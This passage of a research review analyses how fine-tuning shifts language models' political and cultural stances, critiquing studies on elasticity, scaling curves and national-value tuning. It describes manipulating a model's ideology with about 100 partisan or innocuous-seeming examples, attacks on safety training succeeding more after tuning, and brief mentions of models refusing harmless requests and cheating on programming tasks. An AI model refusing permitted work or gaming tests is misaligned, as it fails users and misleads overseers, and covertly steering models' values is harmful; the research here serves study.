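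The theorem has a more basic problem with its signs. Ji and colleagues describe a smaller normalized rate as better compression, but in their printed formula, log M − γ, a shorter code means a smaller γ and so a larger rate. Both derivatives in the theorem are positive, so under that formula later training would improve the model's fit to both the pretraining text and the local data, which is the opposite of forgetting.

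The proof also takes a shortcut that affects the result. Let x₁ and x₂ be the relative weights of one endpoint in D₁ and D₂. The proof replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, but the part it drops is as large as the result it then derives. Without the shortcut, k times the rate of change for D₁ plus the rate for D₂ comes to exactly zero as l approaches zero. The rates still differ in size by a factor of k, but they have opposite signs, and the fit to the small dataset improves. The derivation therefore supports a claim about the relative size of the two changes, but does not show that the local data lose their effect. The evidence for that has to come from the experiments by Ji and colleagues, in which tuned models quickly reverted on film-review sentiment and safety.

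Joint compression is a poor description of how developers build national models. It treats all the data as one mixture in which order doesn't matter, but developers train a national model on the local data last. Suppose the pretraining text gives a certain stance a probability of 10 percent and the local text gives it 90 percent. In a joint mixture, 100 billion local tokens would raise the probability from 10 to 10.2 percent, and 5,000 examples would have no measurable effect. Yet in the LIMA experiment, 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into an assistant, so data that come last must have far more effect than their volume suggests. Those examples may well have been effective because they use a chat format that is rare in pretraining text, so little of that text counteracts them. In that case the format of the data would matter as well as the volume, and the theorem doesn't account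 for format.

The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the endpoints follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items hold much of the total, with the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as their main theoretical limitation, but it matters little because the exact calculation gives a factor of k for any distribution as long as the datasets are independent. The independence assumption is more doubtful here because a multilingual base model has usually seen some text in the national language already, and local newspapers cover many of the same events as foreign ones.

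Both doses easily meet the requirement that k be far above 1. The requirement that l be far below 1 is more restrictive. For a model trained on 5,000 local examples, the later training could use only about 50 examples. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a company that adapts such a model to its own business with another 10,000 examples.

Individual examples could differ in how strongly they pull a model towards its pretraining distribution, even if the volume of data determined the average pull. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tuned assistant models on different sets of 3,000 harmless examples. One set had large gradients, meaning that training on them would change the model's weights a lot, and another had medium gradients. A Qwen model ended up closer to the pretrained distribution after the large-gradient set (a KL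 divergence of 0.14) than after the medium-gradient set (0.18). Attacks on its safety training succeeded 2.1 percent of the time before either training, 5.8 percent after the medium-gradient set and 18.4 percent after the large-gradient set.

Bach and colleagues describe the large-gradient examples as mostly short-answer tasks, which clash with the assistant's wordy style. The format of the answers in later training might therefore pull a national model back towards its base, even if their content had nothing to do with values. Bach and colleagues measured safety, though, and they call their evidence on the direction of the gradients preliminary.

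### Power laws

Raghavendra and colleagues found neither a switch nor an early ceiling when they tested the superficial alignment hypothesis. They changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, and fitted the scores of their Llama and Mistral models with a power law,

P = a × D^(1/b)

where P is the score in percent, D the number of examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. The larger b is, the less each additional example helps. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives a score of 36 percent after 100 examples, 48 percent after 1,000 and 62 percent after 7,500.

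Among the smaller models, b ranges from about 5 for Mistral on mathematics to about 23 for Llama 3 on coding, so doubling the data raises the score by 15 percent of its previous value in the first case and 3 percent in the second. These gains are the main challenge to the hypothesis that a model needs only a small set of examples. If the hypothesis were true in general, the curves would flatten early, and Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that it is "at best, an over-simplification".

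The exact shape of the curve is less certain. In the mathematics example, a straight line against the logarithm of D stays within two points of the power law from 100 to 7,500 examples. The power law also can't hold indefinitely, since it passes 100 percent at roughly 280,000 examples.

The formula is therefore nearly useless for comparing the two amounts of local data. Suppose 5,000 examples closed 20 percent of the gap in values. The formula would predict that 67,000 times as much data would close 32 percent of the gap if b were 23, 85 percent if b were 7.66 and an impossible 185 percent if b were 5. The formula would also have to hold when the data changed from instruction examples to plain text, which these fits did not test.

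Values may not follow such a curve at all. A base model has to learn to solve mathematics problems reliably, but it can already write a competent argument for or against parental blessing, and training only needs to change which one it writes by default. Of the tasks that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, instruction following is probably the most similar to expressing a value, because neither has a single right answer. Scores on that task followed a power law least consistently. Better-suited training data also gave a steeper curve on that task for the same number of examples.

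A side experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues compares plain text with instruction examples more directly. They taught a base model about 100 news events that happened after its original training had ended. Continued pretraining on descriptions of the events raised its accuracy on direct questions about them from 8 to 35 percent, while tuning on questions and answers raised it to 65 percent. That test favoured the second method because it reused the training questions. But the model tuned on questions and answers also did better on new questions that required a further step of reasoning, scoring 37 percent against 16 for continued pretraining. If the same holds for stances, a million tokens of newspaper text may shift a default much less than a million tokens of instruction examples on the same subjects. However, a hundred events is a tiny sample, and the result is weak evidence about what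 happens after billions of tokens.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

To tell which account is right, a study would have to follow individual questions over closely spaced doses, with many samples per question. Average scores at a few doses aren't enough. If stances on family switch after 300 examples, stances on religion after 2,000 and others somewhere in between, the average over all topics will rise smoothly and may look like a power law. Persona selection predicts an S-shaped curve for each question, and that topics absent from the training data will shift at about the same dose as the topics in it. Slow gains that continue at every dose and stay within the trained topics would favour the power-law account.

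Another test compares the tuned model's default answers with the base model's best impersonation of the target population. Naming a country in the prompt brought GPT-5.4's answers closer to that country's without any training. If training only selects a character that the model can already play, the tuned default should level off near what the base model achieves with a good prompt. A default that gets much closer to the population's answers would mean that training had improved the character or created a new one. The test needs a good prompt because a poor one would understate what the base model could already do.

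Later training should reveal the most about elasticity. Ji and colleagues define an elastic model as one that returns to its original behaviour after far less data than it took to change it. In the toy calculation, a model tuned on 5,000 local examples with an r of 1.01 would need about 4,306 equally strong foreign examples to return to even odds. Real training would not build up such extreme odds, because a model learns little more from an example it already predicts well. A fairly quick return to the foreign default is therefore compatible with selection, while a slow one would count against elasticity.

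Training on neutral material, such as mathematics problems, gives a cleaner comparison of the two theories. The problems favour neither the local character nor the foreign one, so persona selection predicts that the default will stay where it is, while elasticity predicts that it will drift back towards the foreign base. The answers should be in the model's usual style, because a clash of formats like the one Bach and colleagues found could also cause drift.

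## Experiments on how few examples change a model's stances

Researchers have to test a model repeatedly during training to tell whether its stances change suddenly or gradually. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues did this with four base models: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The training data was not specific to any country, so the results are about how quickly stances move in general. The next section covers experiments with one country's values.

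### Stances during instruction tuning

Bhatia and colleagues tuned each model on one of two popular instruction sets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, some of them about politics, and the researchers used 255,751 examples from its English part. Alpaca is a synthetic set of tasks and answers written by an older OpenAI model, and they used 46,801 examples from it. Both sets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions rather than to teach it values. The researchers updated all the weights and went through the data three times.

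The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro also labeled 25,000 answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 93 percent of them.

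Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps it takes for that probability to come within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. If the average probability of a neutral answer rises from 30 to 70 percent over 1,000 steps and enters the confidence interval around its peak at step 100, the drift magnitude is 0.40 and the drift time is 0.10. Drift time means little when the magnitude is small, because even a flat, noisy curve has a highest point.

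On immigration, the small Llama gained 0.38 in neutral answers when tuned on WildChat, with a drift time of 0.09. Since training made three passes over the data, this is about 27 percent of one pass, or 69,000 examples. The shift could have been complete much earlier, even after 600 examples, because the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps of 128 examples each, so their first measurement after the start came at 64,000 examples. With Alpaca, the first measurement came at 12,800 examples.

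Both numbers are well above 5,000 examples, a typical small dose. The experiment shows that stances settle early in a long training run, but not whether a few thousand examples would have been enough. Some of the early change may also come from the models learning to answer questions at all, since they started as base models that the researchers had to prompt with the word "Response:".

### How closely the model's stances match the data

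When the researchers tuned the same Llama model on Alpaca, its neutral answers on immigration rose by only 0.01, while its supportive answers rose by 0.15. To explain the difference, they picked out the training examples most similar to the test questions and classified their stances in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3 percent of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67 percent were supportive. Each model had moved towards the stances in its training data, although nobody had chosen the data for its stances.

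Much of this may not be a change in values. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions, so the model had mostly learned GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides. Alpaca's examples were supportive on every topic, including both abortion and the death penalty, which Bhatia and colleagues connect with the general agreeableness of synthetic data. Refusing and agreeing are closer to format than to a view about immigration, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that format stops improving after about 100 examples. This still matters for a national model trained on instruction data from Gemma or Qwen, because it may well learn how those models handle contested subjects.

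A match between data and model also doesn't prove that the matching examples caused the shift. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples showing an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, here meaning instruction tuning.) So a developer who deletes every foreign-sounding answer about family life may still get a model with foreign stances on it.

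### Preference optimization after instruction tuning

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their tuned models with three methods of preference optimization. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. For a better answer w and a worse answer l, it minimizes

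loss = −log σ( β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))] )

where π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ the probability it gave before this stage, β a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the comparison with the starting model. It averages each answer's log probability over its tokens and tries to put the better answer ahead by a fixed margin.

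The researchers first trained on two standard preference sets of 60,908 pairs each. Most stances stayed roughly where instruction tuning had left them. The paper calls the drift minimal, which is a little too strong, since SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. The researchers suggest that most stances moved little because the two answers in a standard pair usually take the same stance and differ in length or tone, so they teach the model little about which stance to prefer.

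To test this explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics. They marked the supportive answer as better in one set of runs and the opposing answer in another. The table shows how much the rewarded stance gained in two models already tuned on WildChat. The 11-topic averages are calculated from results in the paper's appendix.

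| Method and rewarded stance | Llama 3B, immigration | Llama 3B, average | Qwen 4B, immigration | Qwen 4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, support | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| PPO, oppose | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO, support | +0.53 | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.44 |
| DPO, oppose | +0.46 | +0.49 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| SimPO, support | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| SimPO, oppose | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

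Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already tends to take, and moves the model only partway towards one it rarely takes. Their main text reports the 0.46 as a change in support, but the appendix shows that it is the gain in opposition, while support fell by 0.06. This weakens their conclusion for Llama, because 0.46 is not much less than 0.53. Over all 11 topics, Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. Support may have gained less partly because it started higher and had less room to rise. Qwen's results fit the conclusion much better.

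They attribute the asymmetry to DPO's loss, which they say gives the strongest signal when the preferred answer is already fairly likely. The formula doesn't directly imply this. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and every pair gets the same weight, however unlikely its preferred answer is.

A bigger problem with the comparison between methods is that the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The researchers varied the PPO penalty, β and the SimPO margin, but that doesn't remove this difference. They say SimPO's shifts are small because it stops adjusting the model once the margin is reached. But the appendix gives a drift time of 1.00 for Llama's shift towards supporting immigration, while the main text gives 0.34. If the appendix is right, the model was still shifting when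 training ended, as one would expect if the shifts were small because the learning rate was low.

PPO may not keep stances stable in every case either. For Llama tuned on Alpaca, the appendix shows that PPO raised opposition by 0.36 on average, more than DPO's 0.27. But it lists the same drift magnitudes for Qwen tuned on Alpaca, which looks like a copying error, so it isn't clear which model the numbers come from.

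For a national project, the safest conclusion is that preference data can shift a model's default on a value if the paired answers disagree about that value. Fewer than 10,000 such pairs were enough here. Translating a standard preference set is likely to produce a much smaller shift.

At a larger scale, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* also points to instruction tuning as the decisive stage. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only instruction tuning, then compared them with the released models. The two versions of each model scored very similarly on tests of behaviors such as refusing harmless requests, answering harmful ones and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers call this result informal and don't claim it holds for other model families. It also concerns safety rather than cultural values, and it doesn't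 separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of pretraining.

### A hundred partisan answers

Experiments on political ideology have used much less data. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) collected about 6,000 questions on six topics in American politics. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, both under 100 words. The researchers then tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on roughly 1,000 answers that all leaned the same way on one topic, leaving out questions that touched on the other five. They scored the tuned models on all six topics, from −1 if every answer leaned left to +1 if every answer leaned right.

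Fine-tuning Llama 2 on right-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved its score on the economy from −0.66 to +0.59 and its score on race from −0.83 to +0.33. On gender itself, the model reproduced the mix of stances in its data almost exactly. GPT-4, which served as the judge, labelled 43 percent of both the training answers and the tuned model's answers as right-leaning. But on the economy, 70 percent of the model's answers leaned right. Examples about gender can hardly have taught it conservative arguments about taxes, so it must have learned those earlier. This is good evidence for persona selection, since the model seems to have inferred what sort of person would write such answers.

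Chen and colleagues also varied the dose, using 100, 500 and about 1,000 answers on gender. After 100 left-leaning answers, Llama 2's scores on the economy and race approached −1, and its score on immigration went from about zero to −0.7. Another 400 answers had little further effect. After 100 right-leaning answers, the scores on the economy and race moved clearly to the right, and they kept moving, but more slowly, as the data grew. A hundred answers contain perhaps 20,000 tokens, little more than 1 percent of the 1.5 million in a typical small dose, and training on them updated the model's weights only about 20 times.

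The immigration score barely moved after 100 right-leaning answers, then drifted right as the researchers added more. The topics moved at different rates, so tuning probably did not simply switch the model from one character to another. The model may have inferred a character whose views on immigration were less clear. Three sample sizes are too few to show whether the curves are S-shaped, and any flat stretch at the beginning would lie below the smallest sample size.

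In another run, the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan answers into the full Alpaca set of 52,000 examples. Llama 2's stances still shifted substantially, although only about 2 percent of the data was partisan. Local answers on values could therefore shift a model's stances even if they are a small part of a national project's instruction data.

These results exaggerate how easily a value default moves, because the test prompt told the model to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology" without specifying which one. The scores show which side a model takes when it has to take one, but a user who asks a plain question might get a neutral answer. The researchers also gave the models 62 questions from the Political Compass, a popular online test, and used Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. Training on the right-leaning answers about gender moved Llama 2 by only 0.15 on the economy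 in this test, compared with 1.25 in the main test.

Later work suggests that even fewer examples may be enough. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that shifting a model's political alignment takes two to three dozen instruction pairs.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) investigated why tuning a model on one political topic also shifts its stances on others. For each of six topics, they tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of four Llama and Qwen models and compared the activity of individual neurons. About 4 percent of the neurons differed strongly between the two versions on all six topics. Copying the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning model into the original moved its answers right on every topic. Neurons specific to one topic mainly affected that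 topic.

The paper reports that freezing the shared neurons during tuning reduced the spread to other topics by about 20 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, its measure of the spread fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, a drop of 0.21 points, or about a third. If a general political character shaped the answers, one would expect a shared set of neurons. But since most of the spread survived, other parts of the network must carry it too. The test prompts asked for a leaning, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

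### Data that do not look political

Local instruction data will mostly be about everyday matters rather than politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether such data can also shift a model's stances. They tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry, factually defensible prose. On a model judge's scale, its answers in other areas, from criminal justice to the environment, moved an average of 0.19 to the right. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it 0.17 to the left. Just 50 answers to workplace questions, in the style of a human resources consultant, moved it 0.15 to the left. Trivial questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, showed almost no change.

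The shifts were smaller in an open-weight model, the kind that national projects use. LoRA training on the right-leaning economics answers moved Gemma 3 12B by 0.04, and training on the left-leaning ones moved it by 0.09. GPT-4.1 also shifted little on OpinionsQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions. Its signed partisan score, on which higher means further left, fell from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to 0.07 after left-leaning training. A national project with a few hundred local answers would probably see shifts closer to these than to the large ones in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

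The shifts were weaker when Graham and colleagues rewrote the same answers in ChatGPT's usual tone. This suggests that a Slovene writer's own prose would shift a model more than the same opinions polished by a chatbot. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also weakened the effect. The model trained on left-leaning answers kept about half of its shift, while the one trained on right-leaning answers remained significantly shifted in only 2 of 10 areas.

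Graham and colleagues also compared tuning with prompting, which is one way to test persona selection. They put five of the training examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1. This reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects it moved the model less than tuning did, and the right-leaning examples had little effect on those subjects. The gap may mean that tuning did more than select a character that a prompt could also produce, but it could also arise because five examples are much weaker evidence about a character than 200. In the earlier toy calculation with r = 1.01, five examples multiply the odds of the local character by 1.05 and 200 multiply them by 7.3. A fair comparison would need many more examples in the prompt.

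Some of the changes had nothing to do with values. The models given right-leaning training became more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. Tuning had apparently strengthened a loose association with the word "right", as well as whatever political character the models had inferred.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's stances without moving them in the expected direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers differed considerably from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and showed no clear liberal or conservative lean. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*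 (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on that test, but the political content of the data made no difference.

Both Chen and colleagues and Graham and colleagues trained a second model on answers with the opposite stance, which helps to rule out such side effects. A control model trained on seemingly neutral data may not be enough. When Graham and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately balanced economics answers, it still ended up to the right of the original model.

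*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes models tuned on survey answers about one topic and tested on the others. In all but one combination of topics, the model's answers moved closer to the population's. The paper attributes this to overlap between topics, since questions about religion, for example, also touch on politics and gender. But the model may just have learned to spread its answers over the options, which brings it closer to any divided population. The training used only the letters of the options, and the researchers would not expect it to change free-form answers drastically. A study could therefore report closing much of the gap between the model's answers and the population's on topics left out of training, while users saw nearly the same answers as before.

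### Fast shifts and deep ones

The speed of these shifts suggests that the new stances come from pretraining, because a hundred short answers about gender contain almost no information about immigration or taxes. For subjects like these, a national project would need only enough local data to indicate which character the model should play, provided the base model has learned to portray that character well. It is less likely to have learned this for Slovene or Burmese characters than for American conservatives and progressives, whose writing makes up much of the English-language web.

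How quickly a model's stances change is weak evidence of how deeply they have changed. Right after training, a model that has only switched characters could give the same answers as one whose values have been rewritten. The old default could in principle suffer lasting damage from a few examples or remain intact beneath the new answers after many.

The preference experiments give a first hint, because they trained the models further after their stances had settled. Under DPO, the 9,453 contrasting prompts raised Llama's opposition to abortion by 0.90, although the WildChat set that had produced its earlier stance was 27 times as large. Data chosen to contradict the earlier default therefore changed it easily, while the two standard sets, which had little contrast in stance, mostly left it unchanged. Elasticity predicts a drift back towards the base model, but the lack of drift may not count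 against it, because PPO and DPO are designed to keep a model near its starting point, which here was the tuned model. SimPO has no such constraint, and it lowered neutral answers on immigration by 0.17. That could be a partial return to the base model or an effect of the stances in the preference data, and only an experiment designed to test reversal could distinguish them.

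## Experiments that fine-tune on one country's values

Experiments on national values have used from a few hundred to more than 100,000 training examples. At the low end, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, tuned GPT-3.5 on the survey answers of nine cultures. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes two models, each tuned on the answers of the five demographic groups it had represented worst. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, trained three models on Sri Lankan values. The table lists the runs by number of examples.

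| Model tuned | Whose values | Local examples | Training method | Held-out test | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nine cultures, one model each | 550 | OpenAI's tuning service | Spotting hate speech, bias and the like | Not measured |
| Qwen3 4B | Five Chinese groups | 1,003 | LoRA | Importance of God | −14% |
| Bielik 11B | Five American groups | 1,180 | LoRA | Importance of God | 17% |
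| Qwen3.5 4B | Sri Lanka | 120,000 | All weights, or LoRA | Judging pairs of statements | Not measured |
| Qwen3.5 9B, Aya-Expanse 8B | Sri Lanka | 120,000 | LoRA | Judging pairs of statements | Not measured |

Only the two middle runs have a figure for the share of the gap closed, because the other tests count correct answers and don't measure distance from a population.

### Fifty survey questions

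Li and colleagues chose 50 World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion, migration and security, and took each culture's average answer. For Arabic culture, they averaged Jordan and Iraq. Fifty examples were too few, so they had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways, then made two versions of each rewording by replacing some words with synonyms. This gave 500 new examples with the same answers as the originals. The Arabic model, for instance, learned to agree strongly that men make better political leaders, however the question was worded. Tuning one model cost about $6.

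The tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent on 59 test sets in nine languages, most of which test for detection of hate speech, abuse, spam or similar content in posts. A better score may mean that a model classifies insults more as local people do, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a question about parental blessing. The training prompts told the model "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well", or the equivalent for another culture. If the persona theory is right, training on such prompts should hardly change the model's answers when they are absent.

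A smaller test with 65 open questions comes closer to measuring values. Gemini Pro, as judge, rated the tuned models' answers above GPT-3.5's in eight of the nine cultures. GPT-3.5 tended to set out several points of view and call for respect, while the tuned models took a clear position. Part of the improvement may therefore come from taking sides more often, a tendency that Bhatia and colleagues found instruction data can quickly add or remove.

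Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples with everything else fixed, adding 0, 100, 500 or 1,000 generated examples to the original 50. Scores on most tasks rose up to 500 and fell on all of them at 1,000, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Every version contained the same 50 answers, so the experiment varied the number of phrasings, not the amount of information about a culture. A thousand different answers might have a quite different effect, so the drop doesn't establish a limit on what local data can do.

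In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) tuned four models on subsets of 1,000 examples about Arab customs, and also trained on the full set of 3,482. Their tests measure knowledge of customs, proverbs and idioms, so a change in score at either size would not show a change in values.

When Li and colleagues translated their English examples into the local languages, models tuned on the translations did worse than those tuned on the originals. *Cultural Misalignment* cites a similar result by Jinnai, in which a model tuned on English text with Japanese moral norms did better than one tuned on Japanese text with Western norms. A national project evidently cannot make up for foreign content by writing its training data in the national language.

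### A thousand answers and a question about God

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* used survey answers for both training and testing, but on different subjects. Its prompts described 63 groups of Chinese, Slovaks and Americans by sex, age and education. Each model was asked 100 times per group how important God is in its life, on a scale from 1 to 10. It was then trained on answers to some 200 questions unrelated to religion, taken from the five groups whose answers it had matched worst. All five groups were American for Bielik, a Polish model, and Chinese for Qwen3 4B. Since every prompt described a person from a particular country, the test doesn't measure a value default, but it is a good test of whether a model can learn something about one subject from answers on others.

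Bielik's average distance from its five groups fell from 0.34 to 0.28 (the maximum is 1), while Qwen's rose from 0.58 to 0.66. The researchers suggest that Qwen is too small to benefit, or that its earlier training made it avoid answers that might seem dismissive of religion. They tested neither explanation. Comparing the tuned assistant with its base model would be a simple way to check the second.

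If Bielik had learned American values, its answers should also have improved for the 12 American groups left out of training, but they improved for six and got worse for six. Among the other groups left out, its answers improved for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups and got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, with distance increasing by an average of 50 percent for the Chinese. The researchers conclude that tuning raised Bielik's numbers for everybody. This improved its answers for Americans and Slovaks, for whom it had guessed too low, but made them worse for the Chinese.

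The paper's account of Qwen contradicts itself. The results section shows Qwen's numbers rising, but the discussion credits its better American scores to a shift towards secular answers, which are the lower numbers. The results section must be right, because before training Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 even for Chinese people, more than half of whom answer 1. Lower numbers would have brought it closer to them, but the distance grew. Training therefore raised both models' numbers, even though one was trained on Americans and the other on the far less religious Chinese. The two models can't simply have learned how religious each population is.

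The training answers were also a poor guide to the test, because each gave only the group's most common answer and left out the spread of opinion. Among Americans as a whole, the most common answer about God is 10, chosen by 39 percent, but the mean is 6.7. A model that learned to always give the most common answer would be at a distance of (10 − 6.7) / 9 = 0.37 from them, further away than Bielik was before training. For the Chinese population, whose mean is 2.8, a model that did the same would be at a distance of (2.8 − 1) / 9 = 0.20, well below Qwen's 0.58. The actual results went the other way, with tuning helping Bielik match Americans but failing to help Qwen match the Chinese population.

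Both tuned models probably also do worse than random answers would. Given the American mean and the share of Americans who answer 10, answers spread evenly over the scale must be between 0.13 and 0.22 away from the American population. They are about 0.30 away from the Chinese population. The target groups differ somewhat from their national populations, but hardly enough for Bielik's 0.28 to beat random answers.

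### Sri Lankan values in 120,000 examples

Muthugala and colleagues first surveyed 205 Sri Lankan volunteers online, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, about what they value. They kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half of the respondents endorsed. Respect for elders was endorsed by 97 percent, but democracy by only 11 percent and opposition to corruption by 8 percent, so the list excludes those two. It seems unlikely that Sri Lankans care so little about either, and unfamiliar wording may explain the low figures. The researchers had noticed that people rated political freedom as unimportant when the question used the term, but supported it when the question described a situation.

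The researchers then produced 150,000 examples from Sri Lankan news articles. GPT-5-Mini selected about 47,000 articles from two outlets, turned them into short situations and explained how each situation supports one of the values. Google Translate supplied the Sinhala versions. Sri Lankans chose the values and checked samples, but an American model wrote the situations and explanations. Every explanation takes a supportive stance, so the examples include no case in which two values conflict, such as respect for elders and independence. The researchers trained on 120,000 of these examples and mixed in 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

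Each of the test's 1,000 questions gives two statements, and the model has to say whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. Before tuning, the Qwen models often gave none of the four permitted answers. The last two columns of the table show accuracy among valid answers, calculated on the assumption that the researchers counted invalid ones as wrong.

| Model and training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Among valid answers, before | Among valid answers, after |
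|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights | 61.0% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 61.0% | 79.0% | 74.6% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 64.5% | 73.6% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73.4% | 56.9% | 73.5% | 57.0% |

By this calculation, the larger Qwen model learned only to use the answer format. The smaller one improved, especially when the researchers trained all its weights. But both LoRA-trained Qwen models gained only one percentage point in English, so nearly all of their improvement was in Sinhala. The 50,000 general Sinhala instructions could have caused much of it, but there is no way to tell without a control model trained only on those instructions.

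Aya-Expanse got worse, mainly in Sinhala, where its accuracy fell from 65.5 to 40.8 percent. It almost never gave invalid answers even before tuning, so tuning could hardly raise its score by reducing them. Muthugala and colleagues don't think this shows that the data are useless for Aya-Expanse. The tuned model was the best of their models at writing English explanations of values, which is what the examples teach, but the test requires judging between statements. They suggest training it for longer, or on examples in the format of the test. Either could raise its score without providing much evidence about its values.

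The best score in the study, 95.3 percent, went to Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that the researchers hadn't tuned. Most models also answered much the same whether or not the prompt mentioned Sri Lanka. Muthugala and colleagues accept that values such as justice and compassion aren't unique to the country, and say the test measures how well a model applies them in Sri Lankan settings. A model could do that well and still give a foreign answer to a question on which Sri Lankans and Americans disagree.

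### How much cultural data reaches a model

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts and small amounts of tuning can't bring out what a model has had little chance to learn, and that cultural content becomes scarcer in the later stages of training. They had a language model label 5.6 million items from public datasets. It found cultural content in 65 percent of a sample of pretraining text, 12 percent of a large instruction set, 18 percent of a preference set and 0.8 percent of a set for training reasoning. The researchers describe the decline as consistent, although the share is higher in the preference set than in the instruction set.

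The change in subjects accounts for about 30 of the 53 percentage points by which the cultural share fell between pretraining and instruction tuning. Mathematics makes up 42 percent of the instruction set and 89 percent of the reasoning set, but almost none of the pretraining sample. If every subject in the instruction set had kept its cultural share from pretraining, the overall share would have been about 35 percent. The rest of the decline comes from a lower cultural share within each subject. In the humanities and arts, for instance, it fell from 88 to 49 percent.

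The drop within subjects may be partly an artefact of the labelling. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from the pretraining text but only the user's request in the instruction data, and a long article is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request. Their sample also gives small languages far more weight than they have in the full pretraining text, so the 65 percent is not a reliable estimate for a real model. The label "cultural" covers food, holidays and many translation tasks, so the share of data that expresses a value must be much smaller than any of these percentages.

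To see whether more cultural data would help, Sahu and colleagues kept only the 474,800 examples with cultural content, 15 percent of an instruction dataset in 67 languages. They then fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an assistant with 3.35 billion parameters, on these examples. Its accuracy on NormAd, a test of social norms, rose from 70.8 to 71.0 percent. Its accuracy on school mathematics in several languages fell from 60.1 to 55.1 percent, presumably because the model lost skills that the cultural examples rarely used.

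The 474,800 examples are four times as many as in the Sri Lankan study, but most are translations of one another. The researchers had translated 50,000 English requests into 66 languages, so the examples can contain only about 7,500 different requests. These requests also concern many countries, so the experiment doesn't show what the same number of answers from one country would do. It does show that filtering a general dataset for cultural content is a poor way to improve an assistant, and the researchers think purpose-made data would do better.

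A second experiment used the full instruction set and labelled each example by subject, task, place and type of cultural content. A base model trained with these labels scored 8.0 points higher on NormAd than one trained without them, and did no worse on mathematics. The labels contain no new information about social norms, so the examples must already have contained useful information that training without labels failed to bring out. Persona selection would predict this, because a label makes it clearer which character an answer belongs to.

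A small share of the training data can still be effective, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where partisan answers made up 2 percent. Those answers all leaned the same way, while the cultural examples in an ordinary instruction set mostly state facts and refer to many places. The consistency of the examples may well matter more than their share. Sahu and colleagues say they do not yet know how much cultural data effective alignment takes.

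### Closer to the population but less varied

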